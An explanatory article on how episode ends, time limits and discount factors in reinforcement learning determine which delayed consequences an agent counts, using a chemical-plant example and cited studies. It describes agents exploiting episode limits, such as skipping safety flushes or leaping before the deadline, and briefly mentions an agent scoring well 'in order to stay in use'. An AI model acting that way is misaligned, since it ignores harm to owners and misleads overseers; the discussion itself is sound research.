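# How episode ends and discount factors limit which consequences a reinforcement learner values

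## What are episodes, returns and discount factors?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Rewards are numbers, and whoever designs the training decides what earns them and over what period to add them up. Two settings determine that period. Rewards after the end of the episode are not counted, and the discount factor shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives. Both settings affect whether a bad consequence that comes long after an action can change what the agent learns.

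At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. For an agent that runs a chemical plant, the state might consist of temperatures, pressures and stock levels, an action might be a valve setting, and the reward might be the worth of that step's output minus its costs. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore treat this as the most important difference from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer.

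An episode is one run of interaction between agent and environment, after which somebody resets the environment or closes the task. A game of chess is an episode, and so is one conversation with a chatbot. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. If the last step is T, the return from step t is

```
G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t) r_T
```

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Take four steps with rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 10. The undiscounted return from the first step is 12. With γ = 0.9 it is 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.29. One can also work backward from the end, because each return equals the current reward plus γ times the next return:

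```
G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1},   with G_{T+1} = 0
```

The zero is part of the definition. Nothing that happens after step T enters the sum.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and favours early rewards, so that agents reach their goals sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. For γ between 0 and 1, rewards matter up to roughly the effective horizon, which is on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps.

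γ can also be read as a fact about the world. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that discounting suits a process that stops with probability 1−γ at every step, for example because a robot may break down. They add the economist's reason, that a reward received early can be invested. Kaelbling and colleagues list both readings and a third, that γ is a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum. The designer's reason for discounting matters. If the process may stop, a distant penalty deserves less weight because it may never occur. But if γ is there only to bound the sum, the distant penalty is as real as any other and the learner underweights it.

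### Value functions and the one-step update

An agent does not know its return in advance, so many methods estimate it. The value function V(s) is the agent's estimate of the return from state s if it keeps following its policy. A related function, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

The standard way to improve such an estimate uses a single step of experience. The agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The learner then moves the old value part of the way toward the reward plus γ times the value of the next state:

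```
V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]
```

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate V(s) moves toward its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose V(s) is 10, the reward is 1, V(s′) is 20, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so V(s) rises by a tenth of the gap, to 10.9. Using the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards the learner has not yet observed is called bootstrapping. The learner can instead wait for the end of the episode and use the actual return. This avoids relying on a possibly wrong estimate, but whole-episode returns vary a great deal from run to run, and the method needs episodes that end.

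A terminal state, where the task is over, has a value of zero by definition. Programs therefore drop the γV(s′) term when the environment flags the episode as done, and use the reward alone as the target.

Murphy gives an example with three squares in a row and a goal beyond the third that gives a reward of 1 on entry. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so each update sets the estimate equal to its target. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal by chance, and only the move from the third square gains value, rising to 1. After the second episode the move from the second square toward the goal has the value 0.9, and after the third episode the move from the first square has the value 0.81. Penalties spread in the same way. One-step updates first lower the estimate for the action just before the penalty, and they lower the estimates for earlier actions only over repeated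 visits.

In value-based methods, the agent uses these estimates to pick the action with the highest estimated Q. In Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, the target is r plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state, and the agent occasionally takes a random action to keep trying alternatives. The policy is not stored separately; it follows from the estimates. If the estimate for an action leaves out a later penalty, the agent will choose as though that penalty did not exist.

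Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network. The agent plays out some episodes, and the learner then changes θ so as to make each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it:

```
θ ← θ + η Σ_t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)
```

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. In practice the learner first subtracts a baseline from G_t, usually an estimated value of the state, so that actions with better returns than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Methods that learn a value function for this purpose are called actor-critic methods. They also depend on the return, so a bad consequence that falls outside G_t does not make the action that caused it less likely.

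### Four kinds of problem

The formula for the return leaves open how long the interaction lasts, and the literature has four standard answers.

In a fixed-horizon problem, the designer sets the number of steps beforehand and the agent maximizes the expected sum of rewards over those steps. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the agent "need not worry about what will happen after that". The sum is finite, so γ can be 1. The agent's best action may depend on how many steps remain.

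Episodic problems end when the environment enters a terminal state, such as a finished game or a delivered parcel, and their length varies. Boutilier and colleagues call this an indefinite horizon, meaning that the agent will stop after some finite number of steps that isn't known in advance. Practitioners also use "episodic" more loosely for any training with resets, including runs that a time limit interrupts. An end that belongs to the task is a termination, and an end imposed from outside is a truncation. The difference affects what value the learner should give to the last state.

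When the interaction has no end, one option is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards over an infinite horizon. A steady reward of 1 per step is then worth 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The other option is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. This uses no discount factor, so a recurring loss counts the same however late it comes. But only recurring losses affect the average, because the effect of any single finite loss shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a refinement that breaks ties between policies with equal averages in favor of the one that gains more reward early on.

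They also give an example in which the best action depends on which of these criteria is used. An agent chooses once among three branches. The branches' totals match rewards of 2, 10 and 11 units per step forever, after waits of 2, 5 and 6 steps respectively.

| Branch | Total over 5 steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 after 2 steps | **6.0** | 16.2 | 2 |
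| Pays 10 after 5 steps | 0.0 | **59.0** | 10 |
| Pays 11 after 6 steps | 0.0 | 58.5 | **11** |

Each criterion picks a different branch, with the same environment and the same rewards. The parameters matter as much as the type. With γ cut to 0.2 the first branch wins the discounted comparison. Over 1,000 steps instead of 5, the third branch beats the second by 10,934 to 9,950. (Kaelbling and colleagues name the second branch here, which looks like a slip.)

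Something similar happens with simulated robots. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) took walking and running tasks that researchers normally train in episodes and removed the time limit. They gave the agent a penalty of 10 whenever the robot fell or flipped and needed a reset, and let the rewards after the reset count. They then compared the resulting policies with ones the same algorithms had learned in the episodic versions. The policies trained with post-reset rewards scored higher on the continuing version, though this was the task they had trained on. The change in their behaviour is more telling than their score. Because a fall no longer cut off all future reward, they chose actions that earned more reward but led to more frequent resets. A larger penalty made resets rarer again.

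Designers do not always train on the criterion they care about. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that most leading algorithms optimize a discounted sum of rewards, but the people who evaluate them usually report total or average reward.

### A plant with a delayed failure

Now suppose the agent runs its plant in episodes of 100 steps, numbered 1 to 100. At step 60 it can take a shortcut, such as skipping a flush of the cooling lines. The shortcut adds 1 unit to the reward at step 60, but it causes a failure d steps later, at step 60 + d, with a loss of 500 units. The shortcut has no other effects. The owner therefore loses 499 units overall, whatever d is.

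Three factors determine the values of d for which the learner counts the failure against the shortcut. The first is discounting, because every step of delay multiplies the 500 units by γ once more. The second is the end of the episode, since the return from step 60 contains no reward from after step 100, even if the real plant keeps running. The third is how the learner estimates value at step 100. It can treat that step as final and assign zero to the future, or it can estimate what the plant's condition is worth from there on, and that estimate might partly reflect a later failure.

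### The objective, the algorithm and the agent

"Count" can mean three different things in that question, and the answers can come apart.

It can refer to the training objective, the quantity the designer set out to maximize. The failure counts in this sense if and only if the 500 units appear in the sum with some weight.

It can also refer to what the learning algorithm responds to. In Murphy's row of squares, the objective included the reward at the goal from the start, but the estimate for the first square did not change until the third episode. More training closes that gap between the objective and what the algorithm responds to, but policy-gradient methods have a gap that training does not close. If the objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, its exact gradient gives the term for step t an extra weight of γ^(t−1). At γ = 0.99, an action at step 60 would then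 have about 0.55 times the influence of an action at step 1. Many implementations omit this weight and treat all steps alike, while still discounting the rewards that follow each action.

There has been some confusion about what those implementations optimize instead. The appendix to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which presents a widely used algorithm, describes such methods as optimizing average reward and using the discount to reduce variance. Nota (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the usual update need not be the gradient of any function. Nota also constructed a case in which the exact expected updates drive the policy toward the worst possible behaviour by both the discounted and undiscounted measures, though the case is artificial and does not show that this usually happens. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*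 (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted objective, because the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want in episodic tasks. On any of these accounts, knowing γ in the stated objective is not enough to know what training will reinforce.

Finally, "count" can refer to what the trained agent cares about, meaning the outcomes its behaviour aims at. These need not match the reward. In experiments for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse was rewarded in training for reaching cheese, and one set of mazes also contained a dish. In test mazes that separated the two goals, some trained policies did poorly at reaching the cheese but still competently went to the dish, which had never earned them any reward.

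How far this generalizes is disputed. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal. The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that even plain policy-gradient training can produce a network that learns internally, and that this inner learner may well pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that training performance does not settle the matter because a drive for reward, a bundle of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that scores highly.

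Suppose that training in the plant never penalized the agent for the failure. The agent will then take the shortcut at step 60 whether it wants a high recorded score, has merely picked up the habit, or has some longer-term aim and scores well in order to stay in use. The training record could be the same in all three cases.

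## How much does discounting shrink a cost that comes later?

Suppose the plant runs forever, so that no episode end removes the failure from the return and only discounting affects how much it counts. A failure d steps after the shortcut then counts as 500γ^d, against the 1 unit that the shortcut pays at once. An agent that maximizes the discounted return takes it if

```
500 γ^d < 1,   that is, if   d > ln 500 / ln(1/γ)
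```

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 618.3 steps. The agent flushes the cooling lines if skipping the flush would cause a failure within 618 steps, and skips the flush if the failure would come any later, although a late failure costs the owner as much as an early one. The same arithmetic for other discount factors gives:

| γ | Steps for a cost to lose half its weight | 1/(1−γ) | Shortcut pays from a delay of | Most that rewards 1,000 or more steps away can add, if each is between 0 and 1 |
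|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 59 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 619 | 0.0043 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 6,212 | 368 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10,000 | 62,143 | 9,048 |

The half-life in the second column is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). People use 1/(1−γ) as a measure of the horizon because it is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. The measure is rough, since a cost that arrives 1/(1−γ) steps late still has about 37% of its weight. The plant's failure deters the agent at more than six times that distance because 500 is so much larger than 1.

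Making a distant failure worse does little to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, doubling the loss extends the distance at which it can deter the agent by one half-life, or 69 steps. To deter a shortcut worth 1 unit, a failure 1,000 steps away must carry a loss of more than 23,000 units, and one 2,000 steps away must carry a loss of more than 500 million.

### Permanent losses

One might expect permanent ruin to be different, since the losses never stop. But the discounted sum of a never-ending loss is finite. If no reward exceeds R_max, then all the rewards from n steps ahead onward add at most

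```
γ^n R_max + γ^(n+1) R_max + …  =  γ^n R_max / (1−γ)
```

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards from 1,000 steps onward contribute at most 0.0043 to the present value, out of a maximum of 100. If an accident 1,000 steps from now would reduce every later reward from 1 to 0, the agent would accept it for an extra reward of 0.005 now.

Discounting can also make a permanent loss equivalent to a one-off loss. Suppose the plant's failure causes a loss of 5 units per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of that loss at the moment of failure is 5/(1−0.99) = 500. The agent therefore treats it the same as the single loss of 500, and accepts it if the failure is at least 619 steps away.

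*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the agent never finishes its task for this reason. A robot stands on the first of six squares in a row and has to reach the last. A step from the first square costs 1, from the second 2, and so on up to 5, so the whole trip costs 15. The robot can also stay where it is by pushing against the wall at its end of the row, which costs 1 per step. Pushing forever has an infinite total cost, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is only 10, against 11.4 for the trip, so the robot stays at the wall. It would make the trip if γ were above about 0.92, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of γ could avoid the problem. They still regard discounting as an unreliable heuristic, and would rather define costs in physical units and end the sum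 when the robot reaches its goal.

### Steps and clock time

γ applies per step, so the horizon in hours or days depends on how often the agent acts. If the plant's controller acts once a minute, 618 steps is a little over ten hours. If it acts once a day, 618 steps is 20 months.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines the horizon in game time as T/(1−γ), where T is the length of a step. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, so a γ of about 0.9993 gave it a horizon of 180 seconds. With the same γ and an action on every frame, the horizon would have been 45 seconds. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, so at the start the final result was 15 horizons away and had about three ten-millionths of its full weight.

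The agent nevertheless played the whole game well, probably partly because its reward included signals that arrive much sooner than the result, such as characters dying and resources collected. Berner and colleagues report that these signals were important for successful training. A delayed failure in a plant has no such early signals unless somebody designs them. The team also raised an already skilled agent's win rate by continuing its training with longer horizons. The win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished toward the end of that range.

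### Discounting as a chance that the process stops

Discounting looks less short-sighted if γ is the probability that the plant keeps running at each step. The chance that it is still running d steps after the shortcut is then γ^d, so the expected loss from the failure is 500γ^d without any discounting. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards in this plant makes the same choices as an agent that discounts by γ in a plant that never closes. At γ = 0.99, the plant has a 0.2% chance of lasting 619 steps, and an agent can reasonably accept a 0.2% risk of losing 500 in exchange for a small gain now.

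Whether this justifies a particular γ depends partly on the facts. Under the survival reading, a γ of 0.99 implies an average life of 100 steps, and the probability of a plant running for 10,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴. If the plant has already run that long, γ must have been chosen for some other reason. The reading also assumes that the risk of closure is the same at every step and that the agent cannot change it. But equipment wears out, and a skipped flush may make closure more likely. A constant γ cannot represent such risks, so a designer who wants the agent to take account of them has to build them into the environment.

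Reading γ as a survival probability justifies ignoring a later cost only if that cost disappears when the process ends. If γ reflects the chance that the owner replaces the controller with a newer program, the controller's rewards end at the replacement, but the plant keeps running. The corroded cooling lines still fail, and someone still has to pay for the damage. Georgiev and colleagues allow that discounting might suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but they consider it a large and dangerous departure from the true cost in robotics.

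### Other ways to weight the future

Geometric weights, in which every step of delay has the same factor, are only one choice. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, allows almost any decreasing sequence of weights with a finite sum, and attaches them to the step number rather than to the delay. Hutter defines the effective horizon at step k as the number of further steps after which half of the remaining weight is gone. For geometric weights this is the half-life from the first table, 69 steps at γ = 0.99. For other sequences it can depend on how long the agent has already been running. Applied to the plant's shortcut at step 60, Hutter's examples give:

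| Weights | Weight at step i | Effective horizon at step k | At step 60 | Shortcut pays from a delay of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, ending at step 100 | 1, then 0 | (101−k)/2 | 20.5 | 41 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^i | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 69 | 619 |
| Quadratic | 1/(i(i+1)) | k | 60 | 1,293 |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(i ln² i) | about k² | about 3,600 | about 6,460 |

Under the finite weights, a failure counts in full up to step 100 and not at all afterwards. With γ = 1, which is common in language-model training, the end of the episode is also the only limit on which failures count. With quadratic weights, an agent looks about as many steps ahead as it has already taken, which Hutter compares to the way people seem to plan. At step 60, such an agent would accept the shortcut if the failure were more than about 1,300 steps away, but at step 6,000 the failure would have to be more than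 about 128,000 steps away. Quadratic weights decline as a power of time, much more slowly than geometric weights, so a large loss also stays relevant for longer.

One advantage of geometric discounting is that an agent will still agree tomorrow with the plan it makes today. A horizon that moves with the agent does not guarantee this. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows slightly the longer it waits. If the agent looks only at the current step and the next, waiting one more step is always better, so it waits forever and collects nothing. Weights tied to the step number, like the quadratic ones, avoid this inconsistency because the relative weight of any two future steps never changes.

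### Why designers choose a shorter horizon than they care about

A designer can give late costs more weight by setting γ very close to 1, but in practice this often makes the learned policy worse, even by the designer's own long-term measure.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor used to judge a policy, γ_eval, from the one used to compute it, γ. Their agent estimates a model of the environment from data and then finds the best policy for that model. With little data the model has errors, and a long horizon gives the planner more opportunity to exploit them. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, the one that always takes the largest immediate reward (if there are no ties). As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal under some model grows until it contains almost all of them, and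 the planner can overfit, much as a curve with too many parameters does. Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ, the loss compared with the best policy is no more than

```
(γ_eval − γ) R_max / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ))
   + (2 R_max / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π_γ| / δ) / (2n) )
```

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π_γ| is the number of possibly optimal policies, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the price of looking less far ahead than one cares about. The second is the price of an inaccurate model, and it rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ is therefore usually somewhere in between. Jiang and colleagues left open whether |Π_γ| grows gradually or jumps, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it appears to grow gradually, which makes γ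 a useful dial.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They tested 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and judged policies at γ_eval = 0.99. The planning γ that worked best averaged only about 0.4 with 5 short runs of data, and rose to about 0.65 with 50.

These results are weak evidence about a case like the plant, where a planner with γ = 0.65 would accept the 500-unit failure if it came 15 or more steps later. In the random environments, each action could lead to any of five states, so the effect of a single choice probably faded within a few steps, leaving little to gain from looking further ahead. The bound doesn't rule out a large loss either. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.65, its first term is 97 times R_max, and the most any policy can earn is 100 times R_max.

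*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) gives a bound on the loss from a short horizon that depends on the environment. The bound is small when actions have little influence on which state comes next, or when all states are worth about the same. A recommender system can safely ignore the future if its suggestions today do not affect how people respond tomorrow. The plant meets neither condition, because the shortcut moves it into a state worth much less.

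Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons may be especially helpful when the agent cannot observe the full state. But missing information can be a reason for a longer horizon instead, if the agent can gather it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values information with one that plans only for reward, on tasks where an agent can give up some reward to make observations before it commits to a choice. At γ = 0.9 the two planners behaved identically, because the horizon was shorter than the number of observations they needed. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on a choice between uncertain options.

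Lowering γ has a similar effect on learners that have no model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the one-step value update and proved that a reduced γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as the full γ_eval with an added penalty of

```
λ V(s)²,   where λ = (γ_eval − γ) / (2γ)
```

provided one also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. Penalties of this kind are a standard remedy for overfitting, called regularization. They pull estimates toward zero, which removes a good deal of noise when data is scarce. But the penalty applies to accurate estimates as well. If the learner has correctly found that a plant with corroded lines is worth −400, the penalty pulls that number toward zero too, and the warning that reaches the decision about the flush is weaker.

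In simulated walking tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience, Amit and colleagues scored the final policies by total undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, which is likely when the states that lead to disaster are rare.

Some algorithms also fail at high γ. In a task with a finite horizon, *Reward Tweaking* (2020) found that a widely used actor-critic algorithm failed once γ exceeded 0.99, and suggested that practical algorithms have a largest workable discount factor. It proposes learning a substitute reward so that an agent with a short horizon still earns a high total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. A limit of 0.99 cannot be universal, because OpenAI Five used a 180-second horizon, about 1,350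 steps, and longer horizons worked even better, though it had far more data.

### Criteria that do not discount

In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) study Blackwell optimality, a criterion that dates to David Blackwell's work in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximizes the discounted return for every γ sufficiently close to 1. In the plant, refusing the shortcut is Blackwell-optimal whatever the delay, because 500γ^d approaches 500 as γ approaches 1. The threshold that γ must exceed rises with the delay, from 0.9938 for a failure after 1,000 steps to 0.9994 for one after 10,000.

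Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that maximizes the discounted return is also Blackwell-optimal. They also derive an upper bound on the threshold from the environment's size, rewards and transition probabilities, but the bound is extremely conservative. For two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a horizon of about 26 million steps. A discount factor that close to 1 is manageable for exact computation in a fully known environment, but not for a learner that becomes unstable at 0.99.

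Raising γ part of the way does not always improve an agent's choices. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 immediately and another earns a reward of 6 after one step, then a penalty of 8 after two. An agent with γ = 0.1 takes the safe reward of 1, since the other option is worth only 0.52. At γ = 0.3 the other option is worth 1.08, so the agent takes it, because the later penalty is still discounted too heavily to outweigh the gain. At γ = 0.9 that option is worth −1.08, so the agent returns to the safe action. They show that the best action can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises. A designer who raises γ a little and sees no change in behaviour therefore cannot conclude that the horizon is long enough.

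The other main alternative is the long-run average reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that tasks without a natural end require it. The argument starts from the usual definition, under which a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state, but a neural network of limited size usually cannot represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may do better from a cold start and another when the plant is near overload, and the definition does not determine which is better overall.

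To rank policies in a task that never ends, we have to average their values over states. Weighting by the starting states gives too much importance to the beginning of the task. If we instead weight each state by how often the policy visits it, the average discounted value equals the average reward divided by 1−γ, so the policies rank in the same order whatever the discount factor γ.

γ can still cause problems in ordinary algorithms. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximizing that average over states, so its choice depends on γ, just as the best of Kaelbling and colleagues' three branches did. Naik and colleagues note that raising γ close enough to 1 would fix the problem, but that nobody knows in advance how close is enough, because that depends on how long actions take to have their consequences.

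The average still ignores one-off losses, so for the plant the three criteria come out as follows:

| Criterion | One-off loss of 500 | Loss of 5 per step forever |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Deters the shortcut up to a delay of 618 steps | Deters the shortcut up to a delay of 618 steps |
| Long-run average reward | Never deters it | Deters it at any delay |
| Blackwell optimality | Deters it at any delay | Deters it at any delay |

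Blackwell optimality looks best here, but it shares a troubling feature with the average-reward criterion. Suppose the shortcut also raised output by 0.001 units per step forever. Over an unlimited future, that gain would exceed any finite one-off loss, so under both criteria the agent should take the shortcut even if it caused a disaster of that kind.

Irreversible damage also causes problems for the algorithms. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that almost all recent methods for finding average-optimal policies rely on strong assumptions about the environment, such as ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was. A plant that can be permanently ruined violates that assumption. Hutter objects that the real world violates it too, and gives the example of losing an arm.

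## What does an agent learn when reward stops at a fixed time?

Ending an episode at a fixed step cuts off later losses more abruptly than discounting does. Suppose the plant runs in episodes of 100 steps with γ = 1, and skipping the flush causes the 500-unit failure 50 steps later. Under the best policy, the agent does not skip the flush at step 40, because the failure would come at step 90 and it would lose 499 units overall. At step 60 it does skip the flush, because the failure would come at step 110, after the last reward, and the return would include only the gain of 1 unit.

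Suppose that the designer really does want the most reward within 100 steps, so that the time limit is part of the objective. One can then find the best policy by backward induction, a calculation that starts at the last step and works toward the first. Let V_k(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from state s with k steps left:

```
V_0(s) = 0
V_k(s) = max over actions a of  E[ r(s, a) + V_{k−1}(s′) ]
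```

With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, since V_0 is zero in every state. That gives V_1, which is used to find the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the start. The best action depends on the number of steps left, k, as well as the state, s, so it can differ at different times even when the plant is in the same condition.

A failure that comes 50 steps after a skipped flush falls inside the 100-step episode only if the agent skips at step 50 or earlier. If the agent can skip a flush at every step, and each skip causes its own failure, the best policy flushes through step 50 and skips every flush after that. The skips gain 50 units and leave the owner with 50 failures after the episode ends, which do 25,000 units of damage. Worse failures would not change this policy, because losses after step 100 have zero weight.

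A longer episode doesn't shorten the reckless period either. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the best policy flushes for the first 950 steps and skips the last 50 flushes, so the reckless period starts later and takes up a smaller share of the episode.

### Agents that can see the clock

Backward induction requires a full model of the environment. A reinforcement learner has to find the same policy by trial and error, which is possible only if it can tell how much time is left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) compared agents that receive the remaining time as an input with agents that don't. Most of their experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

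Their simplest illustration is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that the agent cannot leave, and every step there costs 1 unit. With k steps left, jumping therefore earns 2 − k in total. An early jump is a bad mistake, but a jump on the final step is pure gain. An agent that sees the time can learn to wait until the last step and then jump into the trap. An agent that doesn't see it has to treat every moment in A alike, and its best policy is never to jump. (Pardo and colleagues say this of every episode longer than one step. With exactly two steps, jumping with probability one half would average 0.25, but from three steps on they are right.)

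In Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. A collision has no penalty of its own, so it costs the agent only its remaining chance of getting there, and that chance shrinks as time runs out. For a car one slot from the exit, backward induction gives these chances of success:

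| Steps left | If the car stays in the queue now | If it overtakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **80%** |
| 2 | **90%** | 88% |
| 3 | **95%** | 89% |

The best driver stays in the queue with two or more steps left and overtakes on the last one, when a collision would lose no reward that counts toward the return. But a car nine slots away with nine steps left has to advance on every step. Overtaking each time gives it a 13% chance of doing so, against 0.2% for staying in the queue. The PPO agents that saw the remaining time learned to choose the best action for the time and distance left. The others learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and these mixtures differed between training runs.

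Pardo and colleagues trained agents to move the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, forward in 300-step episodes. The agent that received the time as an input learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". No reward specifically encouraged the leap, but it added distance, and the robot would have fallen only after the episode ended, when a fall could no longer reduce its reward.

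Pardo and colleagues consider the leap correct if the task really ends at step 300. If the robot is meant to keep going, they call the leap unviable and change how the learner values the last state.

### Agents that cannot see the clock

Without the remaining time as an input, an agent cannot distinguish a state early in the episode from the same state just before the end, so the time limit looks like a random ending. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) interprets discounting as a random ending too. With a time limit, however, the apparent chance of ending depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, the episode appears to end from that state with probability 1/T at each step, but if the agent always leaves at once and does not return, the episode never appears to end there.

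If an agent can't observe how much time remains, its value estimates average over different amounts of remaining time. Pardo and colleagues describe a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move loses 1 point and episodes last at most three steps. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. One cell farther away, the episode continues after a Q-learning agent's move two times out of three, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its estimate for that move settles at −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31. This is too low with two or three steps left, when the agent can still reach the goal, and far too high with one step left, when the move only loses a point. The agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time, whereas an agent that observes the remaining time stays put in that case.

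On 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, PPO did better on several tasks and was more stable when it received the remaining time as an input. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, but the one without the time input later stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues explain that better agents survive to the time limit more often, so they more often encounter states that look similar but have different returns. At γ = 1, these differences in return are larger, and training without the time input often diverged. On the Hopper task, agents without the time input never learned to leap at the end of the episode, and at γ = 1 they learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up.

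In the plant, hiding the clock would sometimes also prevent recklessness at the end. Suppose the plant looks the same at every step and the agent can always skip the flush. A skip loses 499 units in the first half of the episode and gains 1 in the second, an average loss of 249, so an agent that has to use one rule throughout will never skip.

But averaging can instead make the agent reckless in both halves. If each failure reduced reward by only 1.5 units, skipping a flush would lose 0.5 units in the first half and gain 1 in the second, for an average gain of 0.25. The agent without a clock would then skip all 100 flushes, including the 50 that an agent with a clock would have carried out.

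The protection also depends on the agent having no other way to tell the time. If the chance to skip the flush comes up only at step 60, the agent can infer the time from it and learns to skip. Pardo and colleagues mention other clues, such as the distance a robot has covered, and note that an agent can count its own steps if the limit never changes. They also suggest that agents without a clock often perform well because they rarely reach the limit or because the discount factor is small enough to mask the effect of not knowing the time. So an agent that behaves carefully near the end of an episode may do so only because it can't tell that the end is near.

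### Ending the episode to stop the losses

So far the episode has ended at a fixed step, but in many tasks the agent can end it. The state after the end has a value of zero, so ending the episode is worse than continuing if continuing would earn positive reward overall, and better if it would earn negative reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows this for an idealized, very general agent, which seeks its own death if rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive.

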